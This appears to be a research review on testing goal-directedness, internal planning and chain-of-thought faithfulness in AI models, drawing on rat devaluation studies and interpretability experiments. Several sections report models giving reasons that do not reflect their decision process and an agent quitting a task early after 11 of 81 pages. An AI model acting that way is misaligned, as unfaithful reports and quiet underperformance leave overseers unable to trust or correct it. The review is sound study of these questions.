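The two agents behave differently when the route to a reward changes but the reward itself does not. Suppose the left lever opens a red corridor that leads to sugar worth 10, and the right lever opens a blue corridor that leads to grain worth 6. The experimenter then puts the rat directly into the corridors, where it finds that the two foods have been swapped. A model-based rat knows which corridor each lever opens and what each corridor now contains, so it switches to the right lever. A rat that has only a stored table of which food each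 lever leads to still has sugar listed under the left lever, so it keeps pressing left until it has gone from the lever through the corridor to the food again.

The agent with the table doesn't plan, but it still counts as goal-directed because it picks the lever for the outcome it expects and stops when that outcome loses its value. So passing a devaluation test is good evidence that an action depends on its expected outcome, but much weaker evidence that the system worked out a sequence of steps. To test for planning, a tester should change the route to the reward as well as the reward's value.

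### What reward training can produce

A network trained only with model-free reward may acquire more than habits. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They used model-free reward to train a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from each moment to the next, on a version of the two-step task. After they froze its weights, the network still adapted to changing rewards through its activity alone, and its choices had the model-based pattern.

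"Model-free" describes how the weights changed during training. It doesn't specify what the finished network computes. Wang's network may have learned to use the transitions between symbols and screens. Or it may have acquired the habit of Akam's more sophisticated player, which is to track which screen is better and respond to that. As long as the transitions stay the same, it is hard to tell from the network's choices which of the two it learned.

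The point matters for language models too, because rewards are part of their training. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) starts from Guo and colleagues' finding that model-free reward training on mathematics problems led a language model to reason at length before answering. The paper treats thinking as a set of extra actions that change the agent's internal state, and examines when reward alone makes them worth taking. It also constructs a simple environment in which an agent learns to think in this sense after training on several tasks, so model-free training doesn't prove that a system merely reacts.

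### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation experiment for artificial agents, but they had not run it when they published the proposal.

Researchers developed this test to study compulsion in people. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but more often kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless. One explanation is that people with the disorder have weak goal-directed control. Consistent with this, the patients knew less about which response earned which outcome. Another explanation is that their habits are too strong. Long practice should produce strong habits in anyone, but de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce them in healthy people through long practice and failed, which is some evidence against the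 second explanation.

A machine version would go like this:

1. The experimenters train two identical copies of an agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one copy briefly and the other at length.
2. They devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. If responses earned red and blue tokens that the agent exchanged for points, for example, red tokens could stop buying anything.
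3. They test both copies without feedback.
4. They test whether each copy knows which outcome each response earns.
5. They silence the pathway inside the network that links the cue directly to the response, and repeat the test.

If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two accounts predict different results:

| Account | Brief or long training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
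|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Keeps responding after either | Impaired | Still keeps responding |
| Excessive habit | Keeps responding only after long training | Intact | Becomes sensitive to the outcome's value |

Silencing is the most informative step. Books and papers describe habits in detail, so the forecast test might well predict that a language model would persist after long training, and that result would prove little. Silencing, like steering, avoids this problem because the input stays the same. The studies that disrupted the dorsolateral striatum in rats followed the same logic.

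This step is also the hardest to carry out. Experimenters must first find a habit pathway that they can separate from whatever represents outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber concede that current architectures rarely have one, because their representations are entangled. Without such a pathway, experimenters have to rely on behaviour, which the agent may have learned from text.

To apply the design to early stopping, researchers could train an agent on jobs where handing in partial work earns points, and then make partial work worthless. Telling the agent about the change would make the test weak, because "partial work now earns nothing" is close to an order to continue, and language models are heavily trained to follow orders. Changing the reward without telling the agent would be closer to what happened to the rats. As an equivalent of the saline injections, this version would also need a copy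 of the agent that goes through the same extra phase with partial work still earning points, in case the additional training alone disturbs the habit.

If the agent still stopped early, the experimenters would ask it what a partial submission earns. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent didn't know the reward. If it answered correctly, that would suggest a habit, but they would still need the silencing step to confirm it.

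### Willingness and ability

Devaluation tests whether a particular action depends on its outcome. Another line of research tries to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal overall. The obvious measure, how well it does, runs two things together, since an agent may fail because it can't do the task or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them with this formula:

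$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\pi}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^* \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c^*}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

*E[R_π]* is the agent's average result, and *E[R_π₀]* is the average result of random choices. The remaining term is the best average result that an agent with the same abilities, *c*, could achieve. A score of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, if towers would average 15 cm with random choices and 17 cm with full use of the agent's abilities, an agent whose towers averaged 16.5 cm would score 1.5/2, or 0.75.

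The difficulty is finding out what an agent could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues measured each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors, ran 10,000 simulations in which an agent with errors of that size picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest, and compared the simulated towers with the ones the model built.

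They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be chance. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each one once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without taking them. Three of its five measurements were above 10 cm, which was more than the height of any block in the experiment.

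In another task, models had to work out how to split the blocks into two towers of similar height and then build them, while the software sometimes changed their actions at random. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well as when building was their only job. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on that alone but did no better than the others on the full task, so it got a lower score, a difference that measuring only success on the full task would miss.

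The longer transcript of a large task might also have hurt the models' performance. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was at most part of the cause.

The same method could be applied to the documentation job from *SkillHorizon*. If GPT-5.6 Sol reliably writes a sound page when asked for only one, we can estimate how many of the 81 pages it should get right and compare that with the 11 it managed. A large gap would show that the model had the ability but failed to use it fully. But the estimate assumes that the model knows how the parts of the task fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked their logs and found that models nearly always did, although in the two-tower tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Training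 may also have given the models goals that compete with the one in the prompt, such as keeping answers short.

A high score doesn't rule out habit, because a model drilled in training to measure every block ten times would also do well on these tasks. Everitt and colleagues warn that weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept measuring the same block, which looks like persistence. They also ran something close to a devaluation test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash, "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Its performance fell, but the message both lowered the value of the outcome and invited the model to slack off, so we can't tell which of the two it responded to. Telling it to "really go for it" raised performance, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

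### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2024 paper by MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, starts from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if we predict it well by assuming that it does. The measure takes a possible goal, written as a utility function *U*, and compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that the system pursues *U* with some degree of reliability, and the other treats every action as equally likely. For a single choice among *n* actions, it comes to:

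$$MEG_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\, E_{\pi}\left[\log_2 \pi_{\beta}(a) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_{\beta}(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Here *π* is the system's actual behaviour, and *β* is how reliably we assume the system pursues the goal, set to the value that best fits that behaviour. For example, a mouse chooses between two doors, one of which has cheese behind it. If it always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese improves our predictions by one bit per choice, the most possible with two doors. If it finds the cheese 80% of the time, the gain is 0.28 bits. If it finds it half the time, the gain is zero.

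Everitt, who worked on both measures, and his later co-authors now object that approaches like this one don't account for ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese as much as any other mouse and still score 0.28. The measure also cannot distinguish habit from goal-directed action when the environment doesn't change. Before devaluation, the model-based and model-free rats press the same levers, so any hypothesis about what they want predicts both equally well. The hypothesis that the rat is after good food will fail for the model-free rat only if the scoring includes choices made after the sugar has lost its value.

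In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because attempts to infer goals from behaviour and attempts to find them in a network's internal states both rest on the researcher's assumptions. The same behaviour can fit several goals. A rat pressing a lever may want sugar, food in general, or the click that the lever makes, and each of these hypotheses predicts more pressing. Someone who scores a system only against the goal in its prompt can also miss whatever else attracts it, such as the useless key that drew the grid-world agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

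The objection is strong against any single number meant to measure how goal-directed a system is, because the number changes with the goal, alternatives and environment the researcher chose. It is weaker against devaluation. The experimenter chooses to test sugar rather than the lever's click as the rat's goal, but whether the rat stops pressing when the sugar is spoiled doesn't depend on the observer. If the rat keeps pressing, the experimenter can silence the click to test whether that was the goal.

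## Is there a plan inside the system, and does it cause the action?

A system can ignore a plan it has written or follow one it never writes down. To test whether a system has an internal plan and acts on it, researchers look inside the network for activity that represents a later step before the system reaches it. They then change that activity and watch what the system does. So far they have mostly done this on small tasks, such as finishing a rhyme, crossing a grid, pushing boxes and playing chess.

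### Reading a plan and changing it

Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can predict the last word of a line of verse from the network's activity at the start of the line. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons, which can overlap, why a probe might read off a system's future options: the network may store facts about its surroundings from which the options follow, it may have computed the consequences of each option, or the probe may have learned to compute them itself. To rule out the third, researchers can train the same probe on the raw input or on a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, the probe is computing the consequences itself.

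Information may play no part in what a network does, even if the network computed it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the task requires no planning.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers can steer the activity, as in the experiments with emotion vectors, or set part of it to zero. In patching, they replace the activity at one point with activity recorded at the same point during a run on a different input.

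Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for internal planning in a language model. The first, forward planning, is that a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea more than one step later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write intermediate words that prepare for that word or idea. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it meets only the forward condition. Such a system has something like a goal, though planning also requires working out how to reach it.

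### A rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyming couplets make a good test of planning because the second line has to make sense and end on a sound fixed by the first. A model could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or choose the last word early and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, to improvise.

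The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced this second line, they trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

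When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it was more likely to end the line with "habit", and it changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed only if they did so at the line break.

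They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but does lead up to its last word. Changing the plan therefore changed both the last word and the words before it, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

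It is less clear how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their stand-in missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

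### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Three papers from 2026 took the question to models that anyone can download, and reached different verdicts.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that ended in one rhyme, such as "pain", and first lines that ended in another, such as "sick". They then averaged the model's activity at the end of each set and computed a steering vector:

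$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}})$$

Here each *x̄* is the average activity for one set of lines, and the factor of 1.5 makes the effect more consistent. The researchers added *v* at a single point, usually the last word of the first line, and let the model write the second line. Except for a few models that rhymed poorly, the models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one.

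To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. One model had rhymed "brick" with a line ending "enduring every trick". If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should still tend to write "trick" when it saw only "And stood for years, enduring every". In all 23 models, the replacement word had the right rhyme more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a different rhyme, the replacement word matched that rhyme about as reliably. The paper concludes that such planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

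Hanna and Ameisen studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a task easier than writing verse. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the coming word were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them to five times their normal strength greatly improved the models that had failed. In a related task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but didn't choose a verb to match, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

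When writing couplets, the Qwen-3 models seemed to produce most of the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model take the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features there, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words in between also changed, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme, since a steered model was as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the altered wording. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning, though they found occasional features that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

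Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text language models store the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next word. The researchers then patched the model's activity at the line break. For example, if the first line ended in "fright", they replaced that activity with activity from a version of the line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

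At the best layer this worked 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, and almost never in any other model. In the others, the rhyme continued to depend on the word "fright", and patching there usually changed it. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme came to depend on the line break instead of that word about halfway through the network. Five attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another, were responsible for most of this shift. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be chance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found the same mismatch in a small Gemma model, where the line break encoded which word the line had ended on but did not control the rhyme.

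### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Main place of intervention | Test of the words in between | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Last word of the first line | Refill the last word with the first line removed and steering off | All 23 models plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Refill the last word with the first line kept and steering on | Larger models plan forward, with little backward planning |
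| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break, separately | None | Only Gemma-3-27B uses a plan at the line break |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Steering the word "pain" towards "sick" changes how the model represents a word it has already read. Even a model with no plan would respond to that, because it would retrieve the wrong sound when it reached the end of the second line and needed a rhyme. Steering at the line break is more informative. The line break has no sound of its own, so any rhyme stored there must have been added by the model. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break, and the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two studies' measurements therefore agree where they overlap.

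The tests of the words in between also differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and turned the steering off, so only those words could bring back the rhyme. Their test can therefore detect slight preparation, but it may also overestimate it. A first line about the night can lead to a second line about darkness, which is easy to finish with "light" whether or not the model was preparing a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, and its direct push towards the new rhyme may have hidden a small contribution from the wording.

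Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B provides the best evidence of a plan. Ma and Rui showed that activity at its line break controls the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that steering there also affects the words between the line break and the rhyme, about as much as steering at the last word does. For most of the other models, "universal" planning seems to overstate what the experiments found. Larger models might plan more, since Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with size. But size is evidently not enough, because Llama-3.1-70B kept no usable information about the rhyme at the line break.

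### An agent with a blurred map

Crossing a grid can require planning further ahead than writing a couplet, because the goal may be twenty moves away, while a couplet ends within a dozen words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model was given the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

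On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent wasn't just favouring one direction.

The agent could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than it did without a key on the grid (71.4% against 75.5%). The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress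 in games, which would make picking up the key closer to a habit than a plan.

An agent may also make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly. To check this, the researchers trained a probe to decode the model's representation of each square. The decoded map usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it missed many walls. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been accurate. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids.

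This suggests that many of the errors were sensible moves based on an inaccurate map, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally from the agent, so even a randomly misplaced goal would make many wrong moves look optimal. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if it were navigating by the decoded map. The researchers attribute this to having to pick a single square for each blurred position. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the true grid did, though extra candidates make any map easier to fit.

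A second decoder tried to read the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity recorded before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activity recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. It got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases using the earlier activity, and did worse using the later activity. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to decode but the longer route harder. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a lenient comparison because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move.

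The researchers also made a first attempt at patching, using grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching changed the agent's choices only when they replaced the activity at every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the action. The first is much like showing the model a different grid, and the second is much like giving it a different decision, so neither shows that a map or a plan connects the grid to the decision. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did nothing. The model contains readable information about the grid and its coming moves, but nobody has shown that it uses the map the probe found to choose those moves.

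### A planner that nobody programmed

The evidence is better for some networks that play games. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned from reward alone, with no built-in planner and no explicit model of the game. It ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

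The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. As arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes predicted these moves far better from the network's activity than from the raw board. Over time, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some cases the network dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan improved, as we would expect if the network was still searching.

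They then changed the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. To make it choose the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long route. At the best layer, the agent took the long route and still solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added random vectors of similar size. In the box levels, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

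This is strong evidence that the plan guides the agent, because the researchers marked only the start of the long route and the agent had to fill in the rest. Part of the effect may have come from blocking the short route, since they kept the "never" vectors in place at every step, but the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once it represented these routes well. Model-free reward can therefore produce a system that plans, whereas behaviour on the two-step task could not establish that Wang's network planned.

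### Looking two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so that it proposed a move after a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The knight move looks bad unless the player foresees the rook move.

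The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. The replacement activity came from a slightly altered board, chosen so that the change affected Leela strongly and the weaker network only slightly. Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Patching other squares had much less effect, except for the altered square itself and the square where the first move lands.

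One component carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million connections, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

These results concern a single line of play in puzzles chosen because they need look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, so they have shown that it anticipates consequences but not that it deliberates. The Sokoban network comes closer to deliberating, since it sometimes replaced one route with another, but the evidence that it evaluates routes comes mainly from looking at examples.

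A network also does not always act on what it has computed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would have made if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still lowered the probability of the correct move. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted towards safer play.

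When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The network probably didn't need a different training objective, because Leela's training method would nearly always have favoured the correct move in the failed puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

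If a probe found an accurate count of the 70 missing pages in the agent that stopped at page 11, that would be evidence that the agent had not registered the job as complete. But it might still have submitted because a tendency to wrap up overrode the count, as safe play overrode Leela's sacrifices. To find out, researchers would have to change the count and the tendency separately and see which change kept the agent working.

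## Does written reasoning guide the decision?

Language agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. The agent that stopped at page 11 might have written, for example, that the remaining pages only repeated earlier ones. But it might have submitted no matter what it wrote, even if that sentence looks like evidence of deliberation and gives a good reason to stop.

### Having a reason and acting on it

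Suppose a woman leaves a party at ten. She has an early train, and a former colleague she dislikes has just arrived. Either fact would justify leaving, but if the colleague hadn't come, she would have stayed until midnight despite the early train. Donald Davidson asked in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) what makes one of a person's reasons the reason she acted on. His answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, was that this reason caused the action.

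According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, someone who acts for a reason wants to do something of a certain kind, believes that the action is of that kind, and acts because of that desire and belief. This is only a necessary condition. Some philosophers reject this causal account, and *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers a different one. Still, if a system would have done the same thing whatever it had written, we learn little from the text about why it acted.

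Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. A text can be faithful without having caused the answer, as when somebody correctly explains a decision they made yesterday.

### People misreport their reasons

In Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the target word rose from 10% of answers to 20%. Most students remembered the word pairs, yet they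 explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mother used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they look for a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Students who read a passage from a novel said that its description of a messy crib made it more moving, but students who read the passage without the description were just as moved. When the second group was shown the description, they also predicted that it would have made the passage more moving.

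These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected mistakes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to detect. A shopper could correctly report that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position made it seem so.

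In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported afterwards. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had.

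The participants may have had good reasons for their original choices, but the swap showed that people can fluently explain a choice they never made. If we accept that people can deliberate despite this, then a machine that misreports its reasons may also be able to deliberate.

### Text that does the work

These people were explaining choices they had already made. A model's chain of thought comes before its answer and could affect it. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the text.

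Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model this problem: if 30% of an imaginary people own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four, what percentage of the whole population owns at least four? The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose the correct answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning and let it continue from there. The edit led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and to choose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

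The researchers also cut the model's reasoning short. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Where the reasoning helped, its content seems to have been responsible. Any extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, which could also affect the answer, but accuracy did not improve when the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy also stayed about the same when they reworded the reasoning, which suggests that the phrasing carried no hidden information.

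The difference between algebra and school science makes sense if models rely on written reasoning mainly when they cannot do without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) as finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and other recent experiments support this. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, on questions it had answered correctly. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. These rates are not fully comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the arithmetic and claims in the other tasks. But when they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model followed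 the error 64.5% of the time.

A model that reaches the right answer despite a planted error may still be using its written reasoning, because a careful reasoner would notice the mistake. On school arithmetic, however, the model explicitly corrected the error in only 1.6% of cases, and in 94.5% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A small model with DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning followed fewer planted errors overall, which Jia and Mu attribute to its having learned to check its work. Such checking could make written reasoning look less influential on this test than it is.

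In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared how early a probe could predict the final answer from the model's internal activity with how early another language model could do so from the written reasoning. On exam questions that mostly required recall, the probe did well from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began not far above chance. Its accuracy then rose at almost the same rate as the text reader's for DeepSeek-R1, but the two matched much less closely for GPT-OSS-120B. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, so they were not merely imitations of reasoning.

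When a system uses written steps to compute its answer, whether those steps amount to deliberation depends on what they compute. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.3 isn't deliberation, because it doesn't compare options. But an agent might write down two possible actions and an estimate of what each would achieve. If an experimenter could reliably change which action the agent takes by editing one of the estimates, that would be good evidence that the agent deliberates and that the text is part of the process.

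Usually only a few steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer, and it is hard to tell which by reading them. Du and colleagues had small Qwen3 models resume a solution 50 times from each step and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a step that suggested checking the problem setup made no difference. A similar-sounding step that questioned the coordinates of one point uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text alone, fell well short of the achievable accuracy.

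Du and colleagues also report that the smallest model was likely to answer correctly from the first step onwards in 61% of responses when it reasoned at length, compared with 24% when it did not. They conclude that it had effectively solved those problems before it began writing. That doesn't follow, because the model wrote out fresh reasoning in each of the 50 attempts. Someone who always gets long division right on paper is also likely to succeed from the start, but still needs to write out the steps.

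### Text that follows the decision

A network's activity before it writes anything provides better evidence of an early decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on that activity in five small models to predict their answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured how often a probe, given one question that the model went on to answer "yes" and one that it answered "no", could tell which was which. The figure was usually above 90% on three tasks, including judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. It was between 69% and 88% on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most.

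The researchers then steered the models towards the opposite answer. When one model was steered towards "yes" on a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, it wrote that he was a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found early signals of a model's decision about whether to use a software tool. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play the song. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it noted that the user wanted music, not a change of volume, but still concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and the direction, and the models often justified the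 new decision in their reasoning instead of resisting it.

Neither experiment proves that the early signal determined the decision. Both teams kept steering while the model wrote, so they altered the reasoning as well as its starting point. Early decisions can also change. In the tool experiments, the probe's reading before the reasoning matched its reading at the end a little over 80% of the time. Cox and colleagues found that misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers on one task, even though the models could do that task without any reasoning.

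A probe might also be detecting clues in the request, such as the lack of a suitable tool, rather than a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested this by comparing a probe with a baseline that used only the text, in a system that had to decide whether to intervene or hold back. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above the baseline's 0.63. Its score rose sharply only towards the end of the reasoning. When the system decided without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the same early point, against 0.62 for the baseline. So when this system reasoned, it seems to have formed its decision as it wrote.

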